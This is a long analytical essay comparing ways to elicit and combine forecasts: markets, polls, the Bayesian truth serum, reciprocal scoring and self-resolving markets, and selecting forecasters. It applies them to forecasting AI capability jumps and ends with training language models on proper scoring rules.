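Astral Codex Ten calls play money "a reputation system in disguise". Traders on Manifold can't cash out their winnings, but their profits are in effect a relative score, since a large profit shows that they have beaten the people they traded with. Because Manifold sells its currency for real money, it displays each person's trading profits, which nobody can buy.

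Trading profits are a noisier measure of skill than a Brier score, because a single large bet can determine a trader's result for the season. The Good Judgment Project gave each of its traders $10,000 in play money and ranked them by their final balance. Atanasov and colleagues found that the correlation between ordinary forecasters' ranks in one season and the next was 0.38 in the polls and only 0.20 in the markets. But traders who reached the top 2% did as well as the best poll forecasters once they all worked in the same poll.

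Play money also runs out, which matters for unlikely events in the distant future. In early 2022 Manifold gave a wrestler with no political experience a 9% chance of becoming president. A new user who spent their whole starting balance of 1,000 on No would have pushed this down only to 2%, and would have waited two and a half years for a profit of 35. Forecasting on Metaculus uses up no balance, so anyone who thinks 9% is far too high can enter a lower number.

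### Turning many forecasts into one

A simple average of everyone's forecasts includes some that are months old and some from people with poor records. It also tends to be too close to 50%. The Good Judgment Project's formula corrected these faults one after another.

Being too close to 50% has two causes. Random error pulls forecasts towards the middle, because someone who ought to say 95% has more room to err downwards than upwards. Each forecaster also knows only part of the evidence. Suppose three people start from even odds, each finds a different, independent piece of evidence, and each arrives at 70%. Someone who had all three pieces would say about 93%, but the average is still 70%. Extremizing pushes the average p away from 50% by replacing it with

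p^a / (p^a + (1 − p)^a).

If a is 1, nothing changes. If a is 2, the formula squares the odds.

Suppose two people forecast 30% and 25% on a question three months ago, and three others forecast 15%, 10% and 5% this week.

- The simple average is 17%.
- Dropping the two old forecasts brings it down to 10%.
- If the person who said 5% has the best record and counts three times as much as each of the others, it falls to 8%.
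- Extremizing with a = 2 turns 8% into 0.8%.

The project estimated these settings from earlier seasons. In *Are markets more accurate than polls?*, Dana, Atanasov and colleagues (2019) kept only the newest 20% of forecasts and set *a* to 2. Under their weights, a forecaster with the best possible record could count 10,000 times as much as one with the worst. In the last season, the project set *a* to 1.5 for ordinary teams and 1.32 for superforecasters, which would turn the 8% in the example into 2.5% or 3.8%. The choice of *a* can therefore change the final forecast for a rare event about fivefold.

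### Polls against markets

In IARPA's Aggregative Contingent Estimation (ACE) tournaments, five university teams competed to forecast more than 500 events, such as who would become president of Russia in 2012 and which countries would be free of Ebola by a certain date. Each team chose how to gather and combine forecasts. The Good Judgment Project won every year, using over a million forecasts from thousands of volunteers. Mellers and colleagues report that its combined forecasts were on the right side of 50% about 86% of the time, and that its formula beat the simple average of a control group by as much as 60%. These results show that a well-run poll can work, but not that polls are better than markets, because the project also trained its forecasters and picked out the best ones.

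Over two seasons, the project randomly assigned more than 2,400 of its recruits to a play-money market, to a poll in which they worked alone, or to a poll in which they worked in teams of up to 15. Together they forecast 261 events. The comparison left out the superforecasters, according to Penn Today's *Penn Scientists Show Prediction Polls Can Outdo Prediction Markets*. Atanasov and his co-authors published the results in *Distilling the Wisdom of Crowds* (2017). One co-author, Servan-Schreiber, had run the play-money market in the football study.

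Market prices were more accurate than the simple average of the polls in both seasons. But once the researchers applied their formula, the team polls were more accurate than the market, by 10 to 20% according to Atanasov. The team polls' advantage was greatest at the start of long questions. Teamwork may partly explain this advantage, since team members could share what they knew while the traders worked alone.

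Dana and colleagues removed that difference by using the same people for both methods. They studied 535 people whom the project had randomly assigned to a play-money market. Before placing each order, participants had to state how likely they thought the event was. The study covered 113 yes-or-no questions, which stayed open for an average of 102 days. It scored forecasts on Brier's original scale, on which a forecast of 50% scores 0.5.

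| Forecast | Average Brier score |
|---|---|
| Market price | 0.227 |
| Stated beliefs, simple average | 0.283 |
| Newest 20% of beliefs only | 0.249 |
| The same, weighted mainly by track record | 0.217 |
| The same, extremized | 0.210 |
| Average of the market price and the extremized beliefs | 0.210 |

The difference between 0.227 and 0.210 could be chance (p = 0.15), and it is small, equivalent to giving the right answer a probability of 67.6% instead of 66.3%. Averaging the price with the stated beliefs was significantly better than using the price alone, and came closer to the truth on 85% of the questions. The traders evidently knew things that were not reflected in the price, even though in theory their trades should have put that information there.

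The stated beliefs were most useful in the first half of a question's life, when they scored 0.232 and the price scored 0.271 (lower is better). In the second half, the price scored slightly better. This might matter for AI forecasting, where a sponsor wants to know about a capability jump well before it happens.

### What the market advocates reply

These play-money markets were a weak benchmark. They used order books, so a trader could buy or sell only when another trader took the other side, and the ten most active traders in Dana and colleagues' study placed about a third of all orders. The stated beliefs also did best relative to the market price when the gap between buyers' offers and sellers' asking prices was wide.

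Atanasov and colleagues later showed that this objection was largely right. In the third season the project had randomly assigned more than 1,300 people to either an order-book market or one with Hanson's automated market maker. Over 147 questions the order book scored 0.245 and the market maker 0.211. The order book did worst on questions with few traders and in the early days of a question. In the fourth season the project compared polls with markets that used the market maker, on 136 questions:

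| | Market | Team poll |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary forecasters | 0.215 | 0.203 |
| Superforecasters | 0.173 | 0.156 |

The polls were still slightly ahead, but the difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.13). The choice of forecasters mattered more than the choice of system.

Some of the remaining gap arose because the researchers had extremized the polls' forecasts but not the market's prices. When they extremized the superforecasters' market prices in the same way, the market's score improved from 0.173 to 0.161, which closed about 70% of the gap.

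Market advocates can extend this argument. In both of the earlier studies the market beat the simple average, and the polls caught up only because the researchers could use data from previous seasons to estimate their settings and their forecasters' skill. A sponsor asking about something new may have no data for estimating either. Dana and colleagues answer, correctly, that no formula can extract information that isn't in the forecasts, but this doesn't help a sponsor who has no data for choosing the formula.

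Another reply is that a poll can't beat a good market for long. Astral Codex Ten's *Prediction Market FAQ* argues that if an expert consistently beat a market, anyone could get rich by betting on the expert's opinion. This assumes that people can win enough money to justify the effort. Nobody could get rich in the Good Judgment Project's markets, and Atanasov grants that real money and thousands of traders might have made those markets more accurate.

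*Testing Polymarket's "Most Accurate" Claim*, by Karvetski, compared Polymarket, a real-money market, with a panel of professional superforecasters on 25 interest-rate decisions by four central banks. The panel was more accurate, with an average Brier score of 0.102 against Polymarket's 0.126. But Karvetski works for the company that sells the panel's forecasts, and the panel consisted of proven forecasters while anyone with money could trade on Polymarket, so it is hard to know how much of the difference is due to polling. *Prediction Without Markets* (Goel and colleagues, 2010) compared methods across several thousand sports and film events and found that the Las Vegas football market was only 1% more accurate than a poll of football enthusiasts. Football is a weak test, though, as it was in the comparison of real and play money.

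### From 82-day questions to capability jumps

Half of the ACE questions ran for 82 days or less. They were about geopolitics, economics and public health, and the organisers wrote them to resolve clearly and soon. Mellers and colleagues describe the events as unique, but they trained forecasters to begin with several reference classes, or groups of similar past events. That is good advice for a question about whether a president will lose office, because presidents have often lost office. Atanasov and colleagues leave rare events and long-term trends to future research.

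A later tournament, run by the Norwegian defence research establishment from 2017, collected forecasts from 1,375 people on 240 questions with a longer average horizon of 521 days. Paal reports that its best forecasters outperformed the rest by about as much as the superforecasters had in ACE, although they received no training and couldn't update their forecasts after the first week. Forecasting skill therefore seems to persist at horizons of about a year and a half, but it may not at much longer ones, since Tetlock had earlier found that experts' forecasts more than five years ahead were close to random guessing. The Norwegian tournament didn't compare polls with markets.

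Extremizing could do harm on questions about capability jumps. Suppose three forecasters start from a 1% chance of a jump, and each learns something different and moves to 5%. If their evidence is independent, someone who knew all of it would put the chance at about 59%. The formula with a = 2 instead turns their average of 5% into 0.3%, because it always moves forecasts away from 50%, even when the evidence has raised everyone's estimate from 1%. Real forecasters share much of their evidence, so the right answer would usually be well below 59%, but it would still not be below 5%.

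Judging by Dana and colleagues' figures, a sponsor could skip extremizing and lose little accuracy. Weighting people mainly by their track record improved the score from 0.249 to 0.217, and extremizing then improved it only to 0.210. But Atanasov says it took around twenty questions to learn who was good, and capability jumps will provide far fewer. The sponsor would have to use people's records on other questions that resolve sooner, and hope that whoever is good at those is also good at foreseeing jumps.

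## The case for rewarding forecasters who predict one another

Markets and polls can't reward accuracy until a question resolves. If that takes thirty years, the reward is weak. At 5% interest, $100 in thirty years is worth about $23 today, even to someone who trusts the sponsor to pay it. Other questions never resolve, such as how many people would have died of COVID-19 under a policy that the government didn't adopt.

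Lehmann (2024) reviews more than 25 schemes for such questions in *Mechanisms for belief elicitation without ground truth*, and adds the case in which the event itself would wipe out the reward. If a firm asks an analyst how likely it is to go bankrupt this quarter and pays for accuracy afterwards, the analyst's best answer is 0%, because a bankrupt firm won't pay. A forecaster of global catastrophes has the same incentive.

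Peer prediction can score forecasters without anyone knowing the outcome. Its crudest version rewards people for giving the same answer as someone else. In a computer game that von Ahn and Dabbish introduced in 2004, two players label the same picture and earn points if their labels match. Lehmann points out that a player who recognises an Iberian lynx does better to type "lynx", because the other player probably won't know the species. An expert who has noticed an early sign of a capability jump likewise does better to give the answer she expects from others, and the more elaborate schemes try to give her a reason to share what she knows.

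### The Bayesian truth serum

Drazen Prelec proposed the Bayesian truth serum in 2004. It asks each person for their own answer and for a prediction of how many others will give each answer. Part of the score depends on the answer:

ln(actual share giving that answer / predicted share)

An answer earns points if it is more common than the group predicted. The group's prediction is the geometric mean of everyone's predictions of that answer's share. The rest of the score rewards accurate predictions of the shares.

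Suppose a sponsor asks 100 researchers whether AI will have some capability by 2040. Thirty say Yes, and each of them predicts that 25% of the group will say Yes. Seventy say No, and each of them predicts that 10% will say Yes. The geometric means of the predicted shares are 13.2% for Yes and 85.2% for No. The minority scores higher because Yes answers were more common than predicted. A Yes earns ln(0.30/0.132), or 0.82 points, while a No earns ln(0.70/0.852), or −0.20. The No group also loses 0.15 points for its poor predictions, and the Yes group loses almost nothing.

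Forecasters have a reason to answer honestly because their own opinions are evidence about what others think. Someone who believes Yes will usually expect more Yes answers than someone who believes No. She therefore expects Yes to be more common than the group as a whole predicts, so she expects to score best by saying Yes, as long as everyone else is honest too.

The same idea can also be used to choose an answer. When asked whether Philadelphia is the capital of Pennsylvania, many people wrongly say yes and expect nearly everyone to agree. Those who know better say no and expect to be outnumbered. "No" is then more popular than predicted, so the method picks it as the likely truth. In *Surprising Popularity*, Hanson says a big advantage over prediction markets is that nobody running the method has to learn the truth later. But the example depends on some people knowing the capital of Pennsylvania,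 and nobody knows in the same way what AI will be able to do in 2040.

A more basic problem with using the truth serum for improbable events is that, as Lehmann notes, it works only for answers that fall into categories. If every researcher puts the chance of a jump between 0.5% and 10%, they will all honestly answer No when asked whether one will happen, and the sponsor won't learn how their estimates differ. The sponsor could ask whether the chance is above 1%, then above 5%, but would need a large group each time, because the score depends on the share of people giving each answer.

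Most experiments on the truth serum haven't really tested its formula. The formula is hard to explain, so researchers usually just tell people that they will earn most by being truthful. Lehmann calls this the "intimidation method" and finds that it works. In one experiment by Weaver and Prelec, people who had to donate gave away 44% of their earnings. People who answered hypothetically said they would give 77%, but those who had been told that honesty paid said 47%. Telling them this might have worked just as well without the formula.

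In another of their experiments, Weaver and Prelec made no such promise and only showed people their scores. As the survey went on, people claimed to recognise fewer made-up names, which is some evidence that the scores themselves encourage honesty. The evidence on forecasting is weaker. When Lee and colleagues used the method to predict American football games, even the people who called themselves extremely knowledgeable did slightly worse than media experts.

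### Scoring one expert's report against another's

Miller, Resnick and Zeckhauser's peer-prediction method (*Eliciting Informative Feedback*, 2005) requires only one answer from each person, but the sponsor has to know a good deal in advance.

Suppose everyone agrees that a capability has a 20% chance of arriving by 2040. Each expert studies the matter separately and finds either encouraging or discouraging evidence. If the capability will arrive by then, 80% of experts will find encouraging evidence; if it won't, 10% will. An expert who finds encouraging evidence should think there is a 57% chance that a randomly chosen colleague has found it too. An expert who finds discouraging evidence should think there is a 14% chance that a randomly chosen colleague has found encouraging evidence.

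The experts just report what they found. The sponsor converts each report into a forecast of the colleague's report, 57% or 14%, and scores that forecast with a proper scoring rule. Under the Brier score, where lower is better, the results are:

| | Colleague reports "encouraging" | Colleague reports "discouraging" |
|---|---|---|
| Expert reports "encouraging" | 0.19 | 0.32 |
| Expert reports "discouraging" | 0.75 | 0.02 |

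An expert who found encouraging evidence expects a score of 0.25 from reporting it and 0.43 from hiding it. One who found discouraging evidence expects 0.12 from honesty and 0.30 from lying. So each expert does best by being honest, as long as the colleague is honest too.

To do this conversion, the sponsor must know the 20%, 80% and 10% figures, and the experts must agree with them. For a new kind of event, people disagree about these figures.

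The experts can also do better by ignoring the evidence. If they all report "discouraging" whatever they find, each scores 0.02, which is better than the 0.15 that honest experts average. Gao and colleagues saw this kind of behaviour in a 2014 experiment with online workers, which Lehmann describes. The workers played a simple version of the game over many rounds and could see what each combination of reports would pay. They soon settled on dishonest reports that paid more, while a group paid a fixed fee was more truthful. But the experiment made cheating unusually easy, and telling the truth took no research. A fixed fee might do worse where people have to work to find out what they believe.

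### Reciprocal scoring

In *Reciprocal Scoring*, Karger, Monrad, Mellers, Tetlock and colleagues (2021) recruit forecasters with strong records, divide them into separate teams, and reward each person for predicting the other team's median forecast. A forecaster who thinks the other team is skilled and hard-working should expect its median to be close to the truth, so her best prediction of that median is her own best estimate of the truth.

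The paper illustrates the danger with three forecasters, Anna, Bob and Charlie, who predict how many people pandemics will kill in the next century. They win a prize only if their answers match. They could all say zero without thinking, 100 million after a quick search, or 500 million after serious modelling, and once they agree, none of them gains by changing their own answer. But if Bob and Charlie know that Anna always does the serious modelling, and expect it to lead everyone to the same number, they have to do it too.

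A more formal model assumes that forecasters care about being right as well as about the prize. If α is how much a forecaster cares about the truth and π is the size of the prize, her best forecast is

(α × her estimate of the truth + π × her estimate of the others' average) / (α + π).

In the model, forecasters start with no shared view of the answer. Each then expects the others' average to equal her own estimate, so reporting that estimate honestly is also her best prediction of theirs. A larger prize makes her work harder without distorting her answer.

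People usually start from the shared view that a rare event probably won't happen. In the example with the 20% starting chance, an expert with encouraging evidence puts the chance at 67%. A colleague with separate evidence will say 67% if it is encouraging and 5% if it isn't, so the expert expects the colleague to say about 40% on average. If the expert's pay depends on matching the colleague, she should report 40%, well below what she believes. But if the colleague has pooled evidence from five experts, the expert's best report rises to 62%, so it helps to have teams whose members share what they find.

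### How well reciprocal scoring worked

Karger and colleagues tested the method in June 2021 on ten quantities that they could check on 30 June, including COVID-19 cases in New York, the oil price, the temperature in Sydney and the number of earthquakes worldwide. They recruited 1,479 people online and kept 1,284 after dropping those who rushed, failed checks or gave impossible answers. For each quantity, participants gave a central forecast and four other percentiles, from the 5th to the 95th.

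The researchers randomly assigned people to three groups. In one, the five people whose forecasts were closest to the real outcomes won $100 each. In another, the prizes went to the five whose forecasts were closest to those of a panel of 17 superforecasters. In the control group, a lottery decided who won. The superforecasters competed among themselves to predict the real outcomes.

| | People | Error of central forecast | Error over all five percentiles | Minutes spent |
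|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lottery | 433 | −0.34 | −0.32 | 37 |
| Real outcomes | 423 | −0.53 | −0.61 | 41 |
| Reciprocal scoring | 428 | −0.52 | −0.51 | 44 |
| Superforecasters | 17 | −0.87 | −0.82 | 135 |

The errors are medians, measured in standard deviations from the lottery group's average. Lower is better. On the central forecast, which the researchers had chosen in advance as their main measure, reciprocal scoring matched payment on real outcomes (p = 0.40) and clearly beat the lottery (p = 0.001).

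Over all five percentiles, people paid on real outcomes did better than those under reciprocal scoring (p = 0.03). This may not mean that reciprocal scoring is worse for forecasting rare events, even though the outer percentiles describe unlikely results. The measure adds up the squared distance of each percentile from the outcome, so people score better if they bunch all five numbers together, whatever they believe about the extremes. The group paid on real outcomes gave the narrower typical range on eight of the ten questions, which could explain the gap.

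Lehmann's more serious objection is that the participants were amateurs predicting experts, so they had good reason to think the experts' median would be closer to the truth than their own guess. People predicting equally skilled peers have less reason to think so. The experts also had a real outcome to predict, which they wouldn't have on a question that never resolves. The study shows that people will research a question to match a respected panel, but it is weaker evidence about whether the panel would do the research without an outcome to predict.

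A second study, in the summer of 2020, used the method on questions that can never resolve. Two teams of about a dozen proven forecasters spent two weeks estimating US deaths from COVID-19, first with no change in policy and then under each of 13 policies or policy bundles. Each forecaster's bonus depended on how close they came to the other team's median. The teams couldn't communicate, but they ranked the policies in much the same order, with a rank correlation of 0.83 for 2020. Both teams expected a bundle of mask rules, free masks and a three-week stay-at-home order to save the most lives.

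The forecasters expected about 280,000 deaths in 2020, and there were almost 379,000. For 2021 they expected about 110,000 and gave only a 5% chance of more than 300,000. By the end of September 2021 there had already been 317,000. Two independent teams had agreed with each other while missing a bad outcome that they considered very unlikely. Their ranking of the policies may still have been right, and some later studies supported parts of it.

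In an anonymous survey after the tournament, seven of the 19 forecasters who responded said they had sometimes reported something other than their true beliefs. They put the average difference at only 15%. All seven had used their own team's median as a guide to the other team's, even where they thought it might be wrong, and three had suspected that they knew something the other team didn't.

### Tests on improbable events and replications

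The most relevant experiment for rare events is by Atanasov and colleagues in 2025, which Lehmann summarises. It tested proxy scoring, a relative of reciprocal scoring that compares each forecast with a combination of other people's. On low-probability events, proxy scoring made forecasts significantly more accurate than no incentive did, and it worked about as well as the Brier score. This is encouraging because, when nearly every question resolves No, the other forecasters' average may be a more informative target than the outcome.

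Other tests are harder to interpret. Court and colleagues paid people for forecasts of Australian films' box office revenue that were close to the median forecast. The forecasts beat random guessing, but the same people did much better on another set of questions, where they were paid for accuracy about the actual outcomes. Lehmann doubts that anyone can tell whether the payment or the difficulty of the questions caused the difference. Mandal and colleagues tried a mixture of peer-based and ordinary scoring as a model for long-term forecasting, but all their groups did worse than random guessing.

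Researchers have also used peer-based payment for forecasts of whether published findings will replicate. Lehmann mentions a replication market that settled its contracts at their final prices. This lets the organisers pay everyone without repeating any studies, but a trader can profit just by guessing the final price.

Replication forecasts also allow a simpler solution. A sponsor can collect forecasts on ten studies, repeat one chosen at random, and reward forecasters using a proper scoring rule on that one. Forecasters then have a reason to be honest about all ten, because they don't know which will count. The sponsor only has to offer a bigger reward to make up for the lower chance of payment. This works when checking is expensive, but it doesn't help when the outcome won't be known for years, as with a question about 2040.

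### Markets that settle themselves

Srinivasan, Karger and Chen (2023), in *Self-Resolving Prediction Markets for Unverifiable Outcomes*, propose a market that closes without an outcome. People arrive one at a time, see all the earlier forecasts and enter their own. After each forecast, the market has a small fixed chance of closing. The last forecast then takes the place of the outcome. If someone moved the probability from r to s and the market closes at p, she receives

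b [p ln(s/r) + (1 − p) ln((1 − s)/(1 − r))].

This is Hanson's automated market maker, except that each contract pays its closing price instead of $1 or nothing. With b set to $1,000, a trader who moves the price from 2% to 10% gains $423 if the market closes at 30% and loses $51 if it closes at 2%.

The last few traders get a flat fee instead, because someone near the end could profit by exaggerating. The scoring rule pays more for agreement on a confident forecast than on an uncertain one, so a trader who can influence the final forecast has a reason to push it towards 0% or 100%. If enough people with their own evidence trade after her, her influence fades and she does best by being honest. A sponsor who wants an average of 50 scored traders and ten on the flat fee would give the market a one-in-sixty chance of closing after each forecast.

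How many later traders are enough depends on how good their evidence is. Srinivasan and colleagues prove that the gap between a trader's own belief and the final forecast she expects is at most

¼ [(1 − η)/η − η/(1 − η)] (1 − δ)^k.

Here k is the number of later traders whose evidence she can't see, and η is the lowest probability that any person has of finding any particular piece of evidence. The term 1 − δ is the overlap between the evidence people find when the event is coming and the evidence they find when it isn't. An overlap of 1 means the evidence is useless. For evidence as strong as in the earlier example, the overlap is 0.71, and 16 later traders are enough to keep the gap below one percentage point. If instead 25% of people find encouraging signs when the event is coming and 20% when it isn't, the overlap is 0.998, and the formula requires about 2,500 later traders. Fewer might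 be enough in practice, but the proof doesn't guarantee it.

The proof also assumes that traders start from the same view and that their evidence is independent given the outcome. But AI forecasters often start from very different views and read many of the same papers. Srinivasan and colleagues say the most important next step is to test the market on real people.

### The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament

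The largest use of reciprocal scoring on AI questions came in 2022, when the Forecasting Research Institute brought together 80 superforecasters and 89 experts to forecast threats to humanity. Hadshar, who wrote up the AI results with the institute, explains that the institute used the method for questions about dates after 2030. Forecasters gave their own probabilities and also predicted what the other superforecasters and experts would say, and their scores depended on their predictions about the others.

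Superforecasters scored better than experts, but only because they were better at predicting other superforecasters. The two groups were about equally good at predicting what experts would say. Hadshar notes that superforecasters are a fairly small social group who have spent a lot of time discussing forecasts with one another, so their scores may partly reflect how well they know their friends' opinions.

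The people who predicted others best gave lower estimates of the risk from AI. The table compares the median forecasts for 2100 of all participants with those of the fifth with the best reciprocal scores. A catastrophe means that more than 10% of people die within five years, and extinction means that fewer than 5,000 are left.

| | AI catastrophe by 2100 | AI extinction by 2100 |
|---|---|---|
| All superforecasters | 2.13% | 0.38% |
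| Top fifth of superforecasters | 1.82% | 0.088% |
| All AI experts | 12% | 3% |
| Top fifth of AI experts | 3% | 0.24% |

According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”*, the same pattern held for all sources of risk. Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) found in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* that people who were strongly worried about AI overestimated other people's long-range forecasts of AI risk.

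This may be a reason to trust the lower estimates, since someone who misjudges colleagues' views after months of discussion may misjudge other things too. Hadshar also reports some evidence that people with good reciprocal scores do well on short-range questions. But the top fifth of AI experts was only five people, and the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* later found no correlation between participants' accuracy on resolved questions and their views on long-term risk. The worried participants also misjudged other people's opinions, which doesn't show that they were wrong about AI.

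### Agreeing without doing the work

Any scheme that pays people for matching one another can also pay them for agreeing on an answer that nobody has researched. For a rare event, the obvious answer is that it won't happen. Forecasters can agree on this without conspiring, because each can guess that the others will give a probability close to zero.

Karger and colleagues suggest keeping team membership secret, using more than two teams, monitoring discussions and giving separate prizes for good explanations, but their main defence is to recruit people who would do the work anyway. In the argument about Anna, Bob and Charlie, this is enough only if everyone who works hard reaches the same answer. The experts and superforecasters in the 2022 tournament worked on AI risk for months, and their forecasts still differed widely.

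Self-resolving markets have a different defence. A trader who repeats the current price earns nothing, so a group that ignores the evidence gets no reward. This makes ignoring the evidence less attractive, but it doesn't give anyone a reason to be the first to stop. If later traders will all return the price to 2%, a trader who honestly moves it to 10% loses $51.

### The forecaster who sees a jump coming

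Suppose a forecaster has good reason to put the chance of a capability jump at 40%, and expects the other team's median to be 2%. Under reciprocal scoring, she does best to report 2%. If she reports 40% and the jump happens a year later, she still loses the bonus, because the sponsor has already paid it to the people who said 2%. In a prediction market, she could have bought contracts at 2 cents and made a large profit. The sponsor loses too, because reciprocal scoring discourages her from reporting 40%, which would have been a much more useful forecast than 2%.

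Karger and colleagues reply that a large team will probably find whatever she has found. If each of 50 people on the other team has an independent 10% chance of coming across the same article, the chance that all of them miss it is only 0.5%. This is a fair answer for an article in an obscure language. But if the information is an unpublished result inside an AI company, each outsider's chance of finding it might be 0.1%, and the chance that the whole team misses it is then 95%. Even if one person does find it, the median will hardly move until about half the team believes it.

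The truth serum is better for dissenters, as the example of the 30 researchers who said Yes shows, but it rewards them only if they are more common than people expect. If one researcher in a hundred says Yes and the group predicted two, that researcher loses 0.69 points.

The 2022 tournament avoided the problem by asking for people's own forecasts separately from their predictions of others' forecasts. A forecaster could give 40% as their own forecast and predict that others would say 2% without being penalized. But no money from the reciprocal score then depended on the 40%. The tournament used that score to pay people for understanding their colleagues, and the institute had to hope that the same effort would improve their own forecasts.

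### Mistakes that everyone shares

If both teams have the same blind spot, each will correctly predict the other's mistake and earn a bonus for it. The forecasts of COVID-19 deaths may be an example. The 2022 tournament is also a reason for concern, because the superforecasters had better reciprocal scores than the experts but gave lower odds to the AI progress that followed. Under reciprocal scoring, nobody gains by correcting a shared mistake, whereas in a prediction market an outsider who spots one can bet against it and collect when the question resolves.

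Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock (2022), in *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk*, accept that reciprocal scores are only a "silver standard" and should be validated against real outcomes. They propose pairing every question that will take years to resolve with a reciprocal question, which asks forecasters to predict their peers' forecasts. Forecasters get quick feedback on the reciprocal question, and when the long-term question resolves, the sponsor learns whether the people who predicted their peers well also predicted the event.

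In the meantime, sponsors can run the same check on questions that resolve within months. This would show, for example, whether a team is too slow to expect progress on AI benchmarks. It wouldn't reveal a bias that affects only unprecedented kinds of events, and a capability jump may well be such an event.

### A predicted vote is not a probability

Sponsors can also misread the answers they get. In June 2025 the Forecasting Research Institute started the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), a monthly survey of more than 300 experts, plus superforecasters and members of the public. One question described scenarios of slow, moderate and rapid AI progress by 2030. Such scenarios are hard to resolve, so the institute asked respondents to predict what percentage of the panel would say, in December 2030, that each one best matched what had happened.

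The average answer for rapid progress was 23%, which the institute first reported as a 23% chance of rapid progress. In November 2025 a reader objected that the experts had predicted a share of votes. An expert who is almost certain that 30% of the panel will choose a scenario should answer 30%, and so should one for whom 30% is only a best guess. Similarly, a forecast that a candidate will win 55% of the vote doesn't mean that the candidate has a 55% chance of winning.

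The difference can be large. If an expert expects the whole panel to agree in 2030, an answer of 23% means a 23% chance that the panel will choose rapid progress. But if the expert is sure the panel will split, with 23% choosing rapid progress and most of the rest choosing moderate, the same answer means almost no chance that rapid progress will be the most common choice. The survey didn't record which the experts had in mind, so nobody can recover their probabilities from the published average. The institute corrected the report to say that the average expert expects 23% of the panel to choose the rapid scenario.

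## The case for paying selected forecasters, human or AI

Markets, polls and peer prediction are designed to elicit good forecasts from anyone who takes part. A sponsor could instead find people who have forecast well before and pay them a fee. The argument for this is that a skilled forecaster will do well under almost any reward formula, and no formula will make an unskilled one accurate. The sponsor can also pay today for a forecast about 2040, and a forecaster who thinks a capability jump has a 40% chance of happening can say so without losing a bonus for disagreeing with her colleagues. Her incentive to work hard is the prospect of being hired again, which depends on how well she does on questions that resolve sooner.

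### How much skill matters

Atanasov, Witkowski, Mellers and Tetlock asked whether accuracy depends more on the forecasters or on the system that collects their forecasts. In the Good Judgment Project's fourth season, switching from ordinary forecasters to superforecasters improved the Brier score by about 0.045, roughly three times as much as switching from a market to a team poll. In *Talent Spotting in Crowd Prediction*, Atanasov and Himmelstein (2023) conclude that the skill of the crowd's members may matter more than how a sponsor collects or combines their forecasts.

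The comparison is weakened because the project could randomly assign people to a market or a poll, but not to the superforecaster group. Superforecasters also worked with one another, which may explain some of their advantage. The gap between methods was small partly because the market already used an automated market maker, which had improved on the order book by 0.034. A sponsor with a badly designed market might therefore gain almost as much by fixing the design as by hiring better forecasters.

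### Finding people who will stay accurate

Hiring forecasters on past results makes sense only if skill lasts. Himmelstein, Atanasov and Budescu (2021), in *Forecasting forecaster accuracy*, tested whether it does in a later IARPA tournament, using 326 volunteers and 188 geopolitical questions from 2018. They compared each person's accuracy on the 94 questions that resolved first with their accuracy on the other 94. The correlation was between 0.36 and 0.40, depending on how they adjusted for question difficulty and forecast timing.

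With a correlation of 0.4, someone who beat the average by one standard deviation in the first half could expect to beat it by 0.4 in the second. If scores follow a bell curve, the top 2% of a large group would average about 2.4 standard deviations above the mean, so a sponsor who hired them could expect an advantage of about one standard deviation. That is still valuable, but less than half of their original lead. The average volunteer answered only 14 questions, and longer records should predict better.

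A new sponsor has no records of forecasters' past accuracy, which Himmelstein and colleagues call the "cold start" problem. Their volunteers took about 50 minutes of tests before they began forecasting. Intelligence, thinking style, political knowledge and overconfidence, together with age, gender and education, explained 14% of the variation in accuracy between forecasters. The best single test was a set of arithmetic puzzles with tempting wrong answers. Once enough questions had resolved, past accuracy predicted future accuracy better than the tests did.

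Atanasov and Himmelstein reviewed more than 40 ways to spot good forecasters. Accuracy on resolved questions generally works best, and measures of expertise, such as degrees, publications and self-rated knowledge, generally work worst. For a sponsor with enough time and money, they recommend recruiting thousands of people, asking them at least 100 questions that resolve within six to nine months, and keeping the top 2%.

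If the questions take years to resolve, a sponsor can look for people whose forecasts are close to the consensus, but like reciprocal scoring, this puts anyone who sees a capability jump coming when most others don't at a disadvantage. Atanasov and Himmelstein imagine 20 equally skilled forecasters, 19 of whom give the same answer and one of whom gives a very different answer. That one may know something the others don't. A "contribution score", which measures how much worse the crowd does without a given forecaster, could reveal that person's value, but only after questions have resolved.

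### Training an AI forecaster with a scoring rule

A language model can be trained to forecast without a prize, although the people who build it may want one. A scoring rule can provide the training signal for reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts a task many times and the training program adjusts it to make its higher-scoring attempts more likely.

In *How Proper Scoring Rules Shape LLM Forecasting*, Turtel, Wilczewski and colleagues (2026) trained an open-weight OpenAI model on 7,076 questions that had already resolved. One question was whether the Trump administration would announce a suspension or end of its 50% tariffs on Indian imports before 1 March 2026. The model could use only information available by 15 January. It answered each question eight times, each time writing out its reasoning and a probability. The training program scored each answer against the outcome,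 subtracted the average of the eight scores, and made the better-than-average answers more likely.

Suppose a model answers a question four times, with probabilities of 5%, 10%, 20% and 45%. The table shows how far each answer's score is above or below the average of the four. Scores are Brier scores with the sign reversed, so higher is better.

| Forecast | If the event doesn't happen | If it happens | On average, if the true chance is 10% |
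|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | +0.061 | −0.239 | +0.031 |
| 10% | +0.054 | −0.146 | +0.034 |
| 20% | +0.024 | +0.024 | +0.024 |
| 45% | −0.139 | +0.361 | −0.089 |

The correct forecast of 10% receives the most reinforcement on average, but on any single question, 5% scores best if the event doesn't happen and 45% scores best if it does. The model therefore needs many similar questions to learn the right probability, especially for rare events, because nearly all of those questions will resolve No.

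The usual version of this training method divides each group's results by their standard deviation. Ye, Zhang and colleagues (2026) prove in *AlphaBet* that this can change the probability the model learns to report. In the example, the scores vary almost three times as much when the event happens as when it doesn't, so the division makes the model learn less from the rare Yes. By their formula, training would at that point push the model towards about 4% instead of 10%. With a different spread of forecasts, the error could go the other way. Both teams leave out the division.

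Turtel and colleagues tested their models on 965 new questions, with horizons of 7 to 90 days. Training with the Brier score improved the average Brier score from 0.186 to 0.165. Always forecasting the base rate of 28.5% would have scored 0.204. They also tried four other proper scoring rules. The best four of the five finished within about 0.003 of one another, so for accuracy, training mattered much more than the choice among those four. The choice of rule affected calibration more than accuracy. One rule, which puts extra weight on errors at low probabilities, scored 0.168, but this was a weak test of forecasts near 1% because more than a quarter of the questions resolved Yes.

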